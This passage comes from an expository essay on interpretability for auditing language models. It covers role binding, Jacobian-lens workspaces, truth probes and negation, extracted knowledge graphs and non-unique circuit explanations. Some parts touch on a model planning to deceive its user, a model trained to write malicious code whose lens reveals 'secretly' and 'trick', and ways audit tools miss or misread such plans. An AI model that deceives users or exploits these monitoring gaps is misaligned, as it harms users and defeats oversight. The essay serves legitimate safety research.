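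This makes nodes easier for an auditor to locate than links. The activation at "user" may be enough to justify drawing a `[User]` box. To establish that this user is the one being deceived, the auditor may have to read or edit the activations at many later tokens. If the auditor edits only the activation at "user", the edit could fail, and the auditor could then delete a link that the model uses.

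### Pairings the formula had never seen

A good fit doesn't prove that the network combines fillers and roles systematically, because the formula is flexible enough to fit a separate vector to each pairing. McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld some pairings when fitting the formula. For instance, they might fit it on lists that never have the letter C in third position, then test whether it can represent a list that does.

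If a network had an unrelated vector for each pairing, the formula could fill most positions using the known pairings, but could place the unseen ones only by chance. With *n* unseen pairings, it would be right 1/*n*! of the time, which is a half for two and a sixth for three. The formula did much better than this for nearly all the networks, and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic, five of the six. In validation runs with two unseen pairings, where chance is 50%, it scored 43% on arithmetic and at least 94% on every other task.

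McCoy and colleagues also tried the test on two networks whose structure they knew. The formula fitted both networks well on familiar pairings, but on unseen pairings it succeeded only for the network with systematic binding. So when the formula succeeds on unseen pairings from other networks, the systematic binding is probably in the networks themselves. The researchers count these results as evidence against eliminativism, because the results suggest that symbols still help explain how networks work.

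But GPT-OSS's training data may well have included every one of these pairings, since the researchers withheld them only from the formula. They point out that neural networks often do badly when a familiar word appears in a role it never had during training, and suggest that networks may develop systematic vectors only for combinations they were trained on.

The method also depends on the experimenters' choice of roles. A formula with more roles than the network uses can still fit perfectly, because the extra distinctions can go unused. A successful fit therefore shows that the formula includes the distinctions the network uses, but it may also include some that don't exist in the network.

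The tasks were also narrow. The sentences came from fixed grammars, and a simple program could solve every task. Even so, analyzing GPT-OSS took over 3,000 GPU-hours.

Nearly one edit in ten failed, and McCoy and colleagues take this as support for Smolensky's view that networks are only approximately symbolic. They also found, more surprisingly, that the decoder that reconstructed complex sentences from GPT-OSS's full stops did better with the formula's imitations of the model's activations than with the real activations, on which it had been trained. It was right 96% of the time with the imitations and 71% with the real ones. They think the formula provides a cleaner version of a structure that the model encodes imperfectly. If so, a graph based on the formula would also be cleaner than the model's own encoding, and an auditor could underestimate how often the model confuses who did what.

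### The part that is easiest to read

McCoy and colleagues analysed whole activations and supplied the roles themselves. For everyday monitoring, it would be more convenient to read a model's concepts without having to specify them in advance, as the Jacobian lens does. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, define the lens by the average effect of small changes in an activation on the final layer:

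*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(layer)

The average covers many positions and a thousand prompts, and includes effects on later tokens. Multiplying an activation by *J* and then by the matrix that normally converts the final vector into word scores gives a ranked list of words the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes the lens mathematically as an expectation over the model's anticipated outputs.

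Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction under the lens. The workspace, or J-space, is the part of an activation that you can build from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It typically contains 6% to 7% of the variance in a concept's representation, but has a large effect on what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, then replaced that concept with another. When they swapped only the workspace parts of the two concepts, the new one was among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped everything outside the workspace.

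The workspace can also reveal things a model doesn't say. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens returned "secretly" and "trick". But the lens returns only a list of words, and Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the workspace also binds the concepts in a way the list can't show.

### Looking for roles in the workspace

Dawlah and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 3 12B and an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B, using 2,400 sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse. Each person appeared both as the one who acts and as the one acted on, and both early and late in the sentence, so word order alone couldn't reveal the role.

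They trained probes to tell from the activation at the end of the sentence which role a person had. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Part of the activation | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| everything except the workspace | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| random part with as many dimensions as the workspace | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| workspace | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

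The probes identified roles almost perfectly from the full activation, but less accurately from the workspace than from a random part of the activation of the same size. More flexible probes gave the same ranking.

These scores are for word pairs that the probes had trained on. When Dawlah and colleagues held out one pair, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell below chance for every part of the activation, to 0.283 for the whole and 0.320 for the workspace. They attribute the drop to the setup of the test, since it affected every part. But the drop still means that a score of 0.98 doesn't show that the probes had found a general representation of "the one who acts".

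Tensor products suggest one possible explanation. In the worked example, the grids for the two sentences differ by

(model − user) ⊗ (deceiver − deceived).

A linear probe trained on those sentences would roughly measure how far an activation lies in that direction. For sentences about a doctor and a nurse, its signal strength would depend on (model − user) · (doctor − nurse). If this product is zero, the probe performs at chance, and if it's negative, the probe reverses the roles. A linear probe could therefore fail even if the network uses the same two roles for every pair of people.

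Probes at the token for the person transferred only modestly to new pairs, scoring 0.594 to 0.644 with the full activation and 0.510 to 0.524 with the workspace.

### Changing the report without changing the binding

Dawlah and colleagues then tested whether the workspace affects the computation that assigns roles or only the readout, the model's report about them.

One experiment involved searching for a direction in the model's activations that would make it more likely to name a particular person as the one who acted. On Gemma 3 12B, pushing the activation along this direction raised the log-odds of that answer by 0.94, and pushing it the opposite way lowered them by 0.99. A push of the same size in a random direction had almost no effect.

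A push like this can change the readout without changing the binding. In one example, the log-odds of answering "doctor" rather than "lawyer" were 8.75 after "The doctor treated the lawyer" and −1.00 after "The doctor was treated by the lawyer", a gap of 9.75. A push that added 1 to both would make "doctor" a more likely answer but leave the gap unchanged, so the model would distinguish the sentences as well as before. If the push instead made the model represent the doctor as acting in both sentences, the gap would shrink.

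The gap didn't shrink in any of the three models beyond what control pushes produced. The strongest push on Gemma 3 27B widened it by an average of 0.18. Pushing along the direction for someone who wasn't in the sentence, such as a chef, widened it by 0.22.

This null result is weak evidence because the edits may not have been strong enough. As a check, Dawlah and colleagues swapped the workspace directions for two people, such as the doctor and the nurse. This should have changed the probability of the other person's name by at least 0.05, but the largest change in any model was 0.0048. They edited one token in one layer, whereas Gurnee and colleagues' successful swaps covered every token position.

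Removing part of the workspace did have a clear effect in one model, Gemma 3 27B. Deleting the ten most active lens directions at the person's token reduced the model's accuracy on questions about roles from 99% to 74%. Its accuracy at recalling which person matched a professional cue stayed at 92%, and removing a random part of the same size did little damage. The result held for three versions of the lens. This may be another case where something affects behaviour even though probes can barely read it.

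Qwen3.6-27B showed no such damage. The result for Gemma 3 12B is inconclusive, although Dawlah and colleagues count the model as unaffected. The model's accuracy on roles fell from 88% to 74%, but its recall also got worse, so the test couldn't isolate the effect on binding. Gemma 3 27B's different result could come from its size or from instruction tuning, since it was the only instruction-tuned model.

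### How the two studies fit together

The studies agree that a model's full activations encode who did what. Their results on whether the model uses this information conflict less than they seem to, because the studies edited different things. McCoy and colleagues changed roles across many tokens and layers and usually got the behaviour they predicted. Changing a word's role worked much less well when they edited only that word. Dawlah and colleagues' edits were even more local, so they might have failed even on a model that computes with roles.

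Timing could also explain why the workspace seemed to lack roles. Gurnee and colleagues found that what enters the workspace depends on what the model has to do. "Past" appeared there when they asked for a passage's tense before the model read it, but not when they asked only for the next word, even though the model continued in the right tense. Dawlah and colleagues asked about roles after the sentence. Information in these models moves only from earlier words to later ones, so the activations they examined couldn't reflect the question. Asking the question first would show whether roles enter the workspace when the task requires the model to report them.

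For now, an auditor would have to get the links of a relation graph from outside the workspace, where the auditor needs to propose roles before testing them. Both studies also tested information that the models had just read. A model could plan to deceive its user even if no sentence in the prompt states who will deceive whom, and neither study shows that the model would encode its own plan the way it encodes what it reads.

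## Negation, quantifiers and deduction in learned models

The binding experiments used affirmative sentences, such as "The doctor treated the lawyer", which can be drawn with lines and labels alone. To deny anything, or to derive a contradiction, you also need the cut. A cut negates any graph it encloses in the same way, leaves that graph intact, and can go inside another cut. A language model could answer many questions about negated sentences without having anything like a cut, so its answers alone can't show whether it has one.

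### Truth directions

Many language models seem to have a truth direction, a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. Researchers find it by training a linear probe on labelled statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". A probe that detects truth should also work on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", but early probes often didn't.

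Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, asked whether the probes or the models are at fault when truth probes fail on negated statements. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes generalized to negation on no topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 3.1 8B and all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The kind of probe made little difference in the stronger models, so Bao and colleagues attribute the failures to the models. However, they set a low bar for success, requiring only an AUROC above 0.5. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one.

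How well a truth probe handles negation also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements were almost perfect on other affirmative statements but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning they almost always scored false negated statements as more likely to be true than true ones. By the middle layers, they worked on both kinds of statement.

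An equation from earlier work by Bürger and colleagues explains the reversal. Let *τ* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. After you subtract the average for the topic, the activation is roughly

*τ* × *g* + *τ* × *p* × *q*,

where *g* and *q* are two directions.

| Statement | *τ* | *p* | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
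| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | *g* + *q* |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | 1 | −*g* − *q* |
| Paris is not in Australia | 1 | −1 | *g* − *q* |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | −*g* + *q* |

A probe trained on the first two rows learns the direction *g* + *q*. Its output on the third row is ‖*g*‖² − ‖*q*‖², which is negative whenever *q* is longer than *g*. Poulis and colleagues found that *q* accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation at layer 7 and *g* for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers *g* accounted for more than *q*. Bao and colleagues probed the base version of this model at layer 12, so they might have found fewer failures at a later layer.

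The product *τ* × *p* is 1 exactly when the statement would be true without its "not". In Peirce's terms, *q* tracks the truth of what is inside the cut, and *g* tracks the truth of the whole graph. Early layers mostly encode `a`, and later ones mostly encode `~(a)`. This is consistent with the network applying negation as an operation, although *q* might reflect only that "Paris" and "France" often occur together.

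*Social Priors* (2026) reports that in a larger model, Qwen3 32B, the general direction *g* separated true from false perfectly among both affirmative and negated statements. Across 15 models, its median AUROC on 200 other statements was still 0.96. But at a threshold that passed 1% of the false statements, it typically passed only half of the true ones.

Success on "and" and "or" is harder to interpret. Bao and colleagues' probes generalized to both in Llama 3.1 8B, though less well to "or" on three of the topics. A probe that adds up the truth values of the two parts would output 2 when both are true, 1 when one is and 0 when neither is. It would rank every true "and" statement above every false one, because an "and" statement is true only when the sum is 2. It would also rank "or" statements perfectly, because an "or" statement is false only when the sum is 0. An AUROC computed separately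 for each connective can therefore be perfect even if the activations don't distinguish "and" from "or". A better test would use a single threshold for both.

The truth direction also depends on the model's task. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the truth directions became almost perpendicular to those found without the question. An auditor therefore can't assume that a probe trained on bare statements will measure the same thing in a conversation.

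### What "not" does to an answer

A model might complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" by suppressing words for amphibians, or by building a representation of "not an amphibian" that favours words such as "mammal". Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found both mechanisms in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In the second, which was more prominent, attention first copies "not" to the position of the negated word, and heads in the middle layers then carry the combined representation to the end of the prompt.

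A cut only negates what it encloses, so `~(gas(x))` means that *x* is not a gas, without specifying what it is instead. The model's vector for "not gas", however, makes the model more likely to produce words such as "solid". If an auditor decodes "solid" from that vector and writes `solid(x)`, the graph will contain information that the original sentence did not.

Six open models chose the right answer on 92% to 97% of Zhou and colleagues' affirmative prompts, but on 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Adding "not" shifted the models' preference toward the right answer on at least 95% of prompts, but the shift was often too small to change their choice because attention in late layers favoured words that commonly go with the negated word. Switching off much of this late attention raised Mistral's accuracy on negated prompts from 45% to 66%.

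*Represented but misread* (2026) reports an even wider gap in two base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Probes recovered the truth of every negated statement about geography, but OLMo 2 7B's answers reflected this information only weakly, and Apertus 1.5 8B's answers tended to reverse it. Fine-tuning corrected the answers, while probe accuracy stayed at its ceiling throughout. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 judged the same statements perfectly without fine-tuning.

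Current commercial models still make mistakes with negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any other city is a good answer. When the model got the ordinary version of a question right, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated that answer to the negated one 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40% of the time. Few people ask such questions, so models may sometimes treat the "not" as a typing error. But across the open models, a model was more likely to repeat its original answer when it was more confident of it, although knowing the answer should make it easier to avoid.

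In Gemma 3 12B, "not" shifted the activation at the end of the prompt in a similar direction regardless of the question's topic. This shared direction is the closest thing in these studies to a sign that can negate any content. Subtracting it restored the original answer in at most 49% of cases, so it accounts for only part of the negation. The later layers respond to it by weakening the heads that retrieve the original answer, such as "Madrid", and promoting a default alternative, such as "Paris". When the default is also the original answer, the model is especially likely to repeat it.

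### Comparing a statement with its denial

To find a contradiction, a system has to notice that two statements concern the same event and that only one of them denies it. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, gave models an assumption, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA". The model had to answer that the claim was true, false or impossible to determine. The hypothesis is that it computes

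result = *m* × *p*(assumption) × *p*(claim),

where *m* is 1 if the events match and 0 if they don't, and *p* is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. A result of 1 means true, −1 means false and 0 means undetermined. Two negations multiply to 1, which is the same odd-or-even counting that Peirce's rules use for cuts.

Doan and colleagues tested this by causal abstraction on Qwen3 8B and Phi-4 Mini. They copied from one prompt into another the part of the activation that supposedly encodes whether the signs agree, and the answer changed as the formula predicts more than 99% of the time. For the part that supposedly encodes whether the events match, the figure was 88% to 91% at the end of the claim. When they changed both parts at once in prompts where the answer was "undetermined", the models gave the predicted "true" or "false" in 63% to 99% of cases, compared with at most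 13% when they changed only one. The part for sign agreement, which they had located using only "did not", also worked for "never" and "failed to".

That part could equally be the model's decision to answer "true" or "false", since the two always coincide when the events match. When Doan and colleagues copied it from a prompt whose events didn't match, it no longer behaved consistently, so its meaning may vary with context. The formula also doesn't include quantifiers. "No one visited PlaceA" contradicts "John visited PlaceA", but the subjects differ, so *m* is 0 and the formula returns "undetermined".

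### Scope and quantifiers

A cut shows where a denial starts and stops. In "I do not call customer service often", "not" applies to "call customer service often". Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tried to isolate this skill in GPT-J 6B and Qwen3 4B. They showed each model ten worked examples of a task, extracted a vector that summarises the task, and inserted it into a prompt with no examples. The vector for finding the negating word gave 80% to 90% accuracy on sentences the model could solve with examples. The vectors for marking the scope gave 0% to 50%. Part of the difference may come from answer length, since the scope is usually several words long and a single vector may not be able to control an answer that long.

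Every sentence in that study had one negation. No one seems to have looked in a model's activations for nested scope, which separates "everything deceives something" from "there is something that everything deceives". *On the logical skills of large language models* (2025) includes 5,088 formulas with a negation in front of quantifiers, and *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (2025) measures the probability models assign to each reading of an ambiguous sentence. Both test models' outputs, not their activations.

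Poulis and colleagues' counting task comes closest. One of its statements is "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A beta graph for "exactly two" needs cuts within a cut:

`x, y: german(x) german(y) ~(x is y) ~(z: german(z) ~(z is x) ~(z is y))`

The last part denies that there is a third German city. Probes trained on simple facts also worked on statements with "not" and "and" in later layers, but did much worse on these lists. A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city ones, while a probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. The model therefore encodes something about whether the count is right, but not along the direction it uses for simpler statements. The largest model in the study had 9 billion parameters, so stronger models may do better.

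### Inference inside the network

A proof with Peirce's rules consists of separate steps, and *A Implies B* (2024) looked for such steps in Mistral 7B and two Gemma 2 models. A typical problem has the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", the facts that A and D are true and B is false, and a question about C. The researchers changed the question to one about E, then copied activations between the runs on the two versions to see which attention heads affected the answer.

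In the models studied, four groups of attention heads work roughly in sequence. The first group finds the rule whose conclusion is in the question, and the second moves information about that rule to the end of the prompt. The third attends to the relevant facts, and the fourth selects the letter that begins the proof. The models wrote correct proofs for 70% to 86% of the problems. Three-layer networks trained only on this task were nearly perfect but mixed the steps together, so a correct answer is poor evidence that a model works step by step.

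Most of this activity happened after the model had read the question. Until then, the activations needn't encode that C is true, although C follows from the rules and facts. An auditor who decodes a graph before then may find the premises without their conclusion. The auditor can still derive the conclusion with Peirce's rules, but can't infer from this that the model has derived it.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to 11 laws of propositional logic in four models. One prompt sets A to true and B to false, defines C as "not A or not B", and asks for C. The models used the facts mainly in early layers, the formula in middle layers and the question in late layers. This order stayed the same when the formula came before the facts, so it isn't simply a result of the order of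 the text.

Chen and colleagues analysed only pairs of problems where the model got both right, so their study doesn't explain why models fail. With the facts first, these were 77% of the pairs for Qwen3 14B but only 35% for Mistral 7B, and random guessing would give 25%. The task is also easier than proof. Every letter in the formula has a value that the model knows or can calculate, so the model only has to evaluate the formula, as the players do in Sowa's game. Similarly, GPT-OSS's syllogism results show that edits to premises change its verdicts as predicted, but they don't show that it would accept everything that follows from what it has accepted.

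### When a model misses simple consequences

A set of statements is closed under deduction if it includes everything that follows from it. No written record can list all its consequences, but an auditor might expect a model to accept the simplest ones when asked, such as "Ben is married to Ana" from "Ana is married to Ben."

The largest test of this uses GPTKB v1.5, a collection of 100 million facts about 6.1 million things. Researchers extracted it from GPT-4.1 for over $14,000 by asking for facts about one subject, then repeating this for every new name in the answers. Each fact is a triple, such as (Ana, spouse, Ben), which you can draw as two of Sowa's boxes joined by a circle. After the extraction, software merged relations with similar names.

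*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) checked samples of these facts against web searches, using another language model as the judge, which judged about 75% of them true. Facts that should hold in both directions usually appeared in only one. Only 23% of "sibling" facts and 16% of "spouse" facts were accompanied by the reverse fact.

A fact may be missing only because nobody asked the right question, so Ghosh and colleagues took 100 "spouse" facts and asked GPT-4.1 for the missing counterparts. It returned the right person 9% of the time, no answer 13% of the time and a made-up answer the rest of the time. They conclude that the model can't determine whether a relation is symmetric. A simpler explanation for some cases is that one spouse is famous and the model has learned little about the other. Either way, an auditor who applies the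 rule that marriage is mutual will derive statements that the model often fails to produce.

### A good map and bad directions

Statements extracted from a model can contradict each other, as well as omit consequences. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan. Their most accurate model produced a legal turn 99% of the time. But the street map they reconstructed from its routes looked little like Manhattan, and they concluded that the model's representation of the city was incoherent.

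Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the same model. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from its activations with at least 90% accuracy. To test the streets, they added the direction for one intersection, gave the model a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 77% of streets and in the top five for 93%. Moving the model's encoded position to another intersection usually changed its next turn to suit the new location.

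The errors came from superposition. About 4,500 intersections share a small part of the activation space, and the signal for the current position weakens on long rides when the taxi is far from the destination. The direction for another intersection can then become the most active, and the model may make a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

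In a 2025 follow-up, Vafa and colleagues found that sequence models tend to group states that allow the same next moves. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi model. They argue that it limits the errors caused by mistaking one intersection for another, because a turn that works at one is then more likely to work at the other.

This good map belongs to the model trained on random walks. In models trained on the shortest routes, only 13% of intersections passed the same test, so the original conclusion may well be right for those models. An auditor who saw only the generated routes couldn't tell whether a model had a bad map or had a good one that it sometimes read at the wrong place.

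### Misreadings and real contradictions

A contradiction in an extracted graph may mean that the model represents both statements, or it may come from an extraction error. GPTKB has clear examples of such errors. The software merged "founder" with "founder of", so a company could appear to have founded its own founder. When the extraction reached the name of Alexander Hamilton's wife, a character in the musical *Hamilton*, it treated her as the historical person. Of 50 facts that Ghosh and colleagues couldn't verify, 32 had the wrong object, 9 had a subject that was obscure, ambiguous or non-existent, and 9 had a doubtful relation, probably because of the merging.

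Even a fairly accurate decoder can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an auditor extracts 10,000 pairs of statements that ought to agree, and the model contradicts itself on 1% of them. The decoder reads each statement correctly 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and any misreading in a consistent pair looks like a contradiction. The chance of at least one misreading in a pair is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. About 965 of the 9,900 consistent pairs will therefore seem contradictory, compared with 100 real contradictions, so roughly nine out of ten alarms are false.

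Repeating the extraction helps if its errors are independent. A second run would flag only about 94 of the consistent pairs again, so about half of the contradictions found twice would be real. A third run would leave about nine false alarms. But repetition doesn't remove systematic errors, such as merging two relations every time. To find those, the auditor has to see how the graph was built. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) lets users inspect the decisions about which names refer to the same thing. *GPTKB Studio* (2026) lets anyone build such a collection of facts from any model, and warns that the wording of a prompt can affect which facts are extracted. A contradiction that persists across wordings is better evidence about the model, though the taxi example shows that it may still come from how the model uses its representations.

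### Errors along a proof

Misreadings also accumulate when a conclusion depends on several links. If each link is correct with probability *a* and errors are independent, all *n* links in a proof are correct with probability *a*ⁿ.

| Accuracy per link | 5 links | 20 links | 50 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 24% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

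If each link is read correctly 95% of the time, a proof that uses 20 links has all of them right only about 36% of the time. For a 95% chance that all 20 are right, accuracy per link would have to be about 99.7%. Peirce's rules don't cause these errors, but checking that a proof follows the rules won't reveal them either, because the rules can be applied correctly to a misread premise.

Errors are unlikely to be independent. If a decoder fails on whole texts at once, all 20 links could be right as often as 95% of the time. If its errors fall on different links in different texts, every proof could contain one. The 36% figure, which assumes independence, is therefore only a starting point, and an auditor should measure how often whole proofs survive a check. A conclusion can also be true even if a premise in its proof is false. If two proofs share no links and each has a 36% chance of being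 sound, at least one is sound about 59% of the time.

### Reasoning with an inconsistent graph

Peirce's rules allow any statement to be derived from a contradiction. One way to avoid this is to draw no conclusions until every contradiction in the record has been fixed, but that might never happen for a record as large as GPTKB.

Confidence weights can make a graph with errors more useful. For example, a decoder might report with 95% confidence that Ana was born in Lisbon and with 70% confidence that she was born in Porto. We can treat the two readings as independent, except that nobody has two birthplaces.

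| Possibility | Calculation | Weight | Share after excluding "both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon only | 0.95 × 0.30 | 0.285 | 85% |
| Porto only | 0.05 × 0.70 | 0.035 | 10% |
| neither | 0.05 × 0.30 | 0.015 | 4% |
| both | 0.95 × 0.70 | 0.665 | excluded |

If the vocabulary lists both cities as being in Portugal, the graph supports "Ana was born in Portugal" at about 96%, even though it contains a contradiction about the city. The result is only as accurate as the decoder's confidence figures. The number of combinations doubles with each uncertain link, so a large graph needs approximate methods.

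Repair by minimal deletion removes as little as possible to make the graph consistent, and it doesn't require weights. Here it deletes either the claim that Ana was born in Lisbon or the claim that she was born in Porto. When several repairs are equally small, a cautious auditor accepts only what follows from all of them. Both repairs still imply that Ana was born in Portugal, so the auditor accepts that but doesn't accept either city. If weights are available, they can break the tie in favour of Lisbon.

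Deletion is dangerous when the constraint is a norm, such as the ban on misleading anyone a system advises. If M1 breaks it, the smallest repair could delete the fact that the auditor was looking for. Automatic repair should therefore use only constraints that no real situation could violate, such as the one about birthplaces. Even then, repair can mislead an auditor who wants to know what a model represents. The model may represent two birthplaces for Ana, in which case the repaired graph would describe the model less accurately, even though it describes the world better.

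You can change the logic so that such a contradiction no longer implies every other statement. Nuel Belnap's four-valued logic, which he proposed in 1977 for computers that receive conflicting reports, lets a statement be true, false, both or neither. A cut turns true into false and false into true, but leaves "both" and "neither" unchanged. You accept a statement if its value is "true" or "both". If *a* is "both", you can accept `a ~(a)` without having to accept an unrelated statement *b*.

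Modus ponens in Peirce's form fails if a statement can be both true and false. Suppose *a* is both and *b* is only false. Then `~(b)` is true, so *a* together with `~(b)` is both, and so is the cut around them, `~(a ~(b))`. An auditor would then accept *a* and "if *a*, then *b*", but not *b*. The inference fails at deiteration, which is also the first step in deriving the empty cut from `a ~(a)`. An auditor who gives up deiteration can leave the model's contradictions on the sheet, but also loses ordinary inferences from statements that nothing contradicts, unless the system marks those statements as safe.

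## Is there one right graph for a given network?

Repairing an inconsistent graph only makes sense if it was the right graph to begin with. Two auditors could decode different graphs from the same network, and both graphs could pass every test. A certificate for either graph would then mostly reflect the auditor's choices. Sparse autoencoders already have this problem, since two of them trained on the same data can find different features. The problem can also arise without noisy tools, even when you know every number in the network.

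### One network, two graphs

Exclusive-or is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, *a* and *b*, is 1. A textbook network computes it with two hidden units. The unit *h*₁ is 1 if *a* + *b* is at least 1, and *h*₂ is 1 if *a* + *b* is 2. The output is 1 if *h*₁ − *h*₂ is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

| *a* | *b* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₁ − *h*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
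| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On a *two-step* reading, *h*₁ represents *p*, "at least one input is 1", and *h*₂ represents *q*, "both inputs are 1". The network then outputs 1 if *p* is true and *q* is false. On a *one-step* reading, the hidden layer already represents *r*, "exactly one input is 1", as the difference *h*₁ − *h*₂, and the output unit copies that value.

Both readings correctly predict the effects of interventions. When both inputs are 1, the output is 0. To test the two-step reading, we replace *q* with its value from the run on (0, 1). This sets *h*₂ to 0 and changes the output to 1, as predicted. To test the one-step reading, we replace *r* with its value from the same run and keep the sum *h*₁ + *h*₂ fixed. The hidden units become 1.5 and 0.5, and the output again changes to 1, as predicted. Every other swap also gives the predicted output.

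Some swaps on the two-step reading set *h*₁ to 0 and *h*₂ to 1, a combination that never occurs in a normal run. If you object to 1.5 and 0.5 because they never occur in a normal run, the same objection applies to those swaps.

The choice of reading affects what an auditor can conclude. When both inputs are 1, the two-step reading gives the graph `p q` for the hidden layer, and the one-step reading gives `~(r)`. Only `p q` implies that both inputs are 1.

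Some readings don't fit the network. You can also compute exclusive-or by checking for "*a* without *b*" and "*b* without *a*", but this network can't be doing that in its hidden layer. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same hidden values, so you can't tell from those values which input was 1.

### Causal abstraction

The swaps are a small case of causal abstraction, the method for testing a graph as a hypothesis about a network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define it with two maps. The map τ translates a state of the network *L* into values for the variables of a simpler causal model *H*. The map ω translates each edit *i* to the network into an edit to the simpler model. The simpler model fits if, for every edit the test allows,

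τ(Run(*L* after *i*)) = Run(*H* after ω(*i*)).

You get the same result whether you edit the network, run it and translate its output, or translate the edit first and run the simpler model with it. Mathematicians say the two routes commute.

The strictest version assigns each variable its own group of neurons. Both readings fit it, because *p* and *q* can have one unit each and *r* can have the two units together. A looser version lets you apply a reversible map, such as a rotation, to the activations and then assign variables to the new coordinates. The swap that changed *h*₁ − *h*₂ but left *h*₁ + *h*₂ alone used this looser version. Trained networks often need it. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects were either both matched or both mismatched. The obvious algorithm compares the items in each pair and then compares the results.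 Researchers couldn't find this algorithm in groups of neurons, but they found it after rotating the activations.

### Counting the explanations

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the evidence can single out one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. They trained a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute exclusive-or.

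They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give the right answers when you delete everything else, and found 85 that worked perfectly. For each circuit, they then counted the consistent ways to read its units as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", and found about 536 on average. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each one passed every intervention test. They found 159 matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

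As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the decline stopped being statistically significant after four gates.

These networks had far more capacity than four input combinations require, so they may exaggerate the problem. But there is some evidence of it in language models too. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can explain the same behaviour, and traces this to superposition. A large network can add up small contributions in so many ways that very different sets of parts give almost the same total, and the small difference doesn't change the answer if the total is well above the threshold. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups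 of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative groups were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

### Any algorithm, any network

Méloux and colleagues found many explanations with fairly simple maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the reversible map can be as complicated as you like. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that performs the task, under these assumptions:

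- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Roughly, the theorem holds because the map can carry out the algorithm itself. If every input has its own activation, a complicated enough map can recognise the input and fill in whatever values the algorithm calls for. After an edit, the map has to translate the new values back into an activation that gives the right answer, and the third assumption guarantees that there is one. The theorem doesn't apply to the exclusive-or network because that network breaks the second assumption. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy that assumption, if you ignore rounding.

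They also trained such maps. One task was to complete a sentence about Juana and Kristi that ends "Kristi gave it to" with the name "Juana". The algorithm had one hidden variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. With a non-linear map, the algorithm passed 100% of the intervention tests on language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

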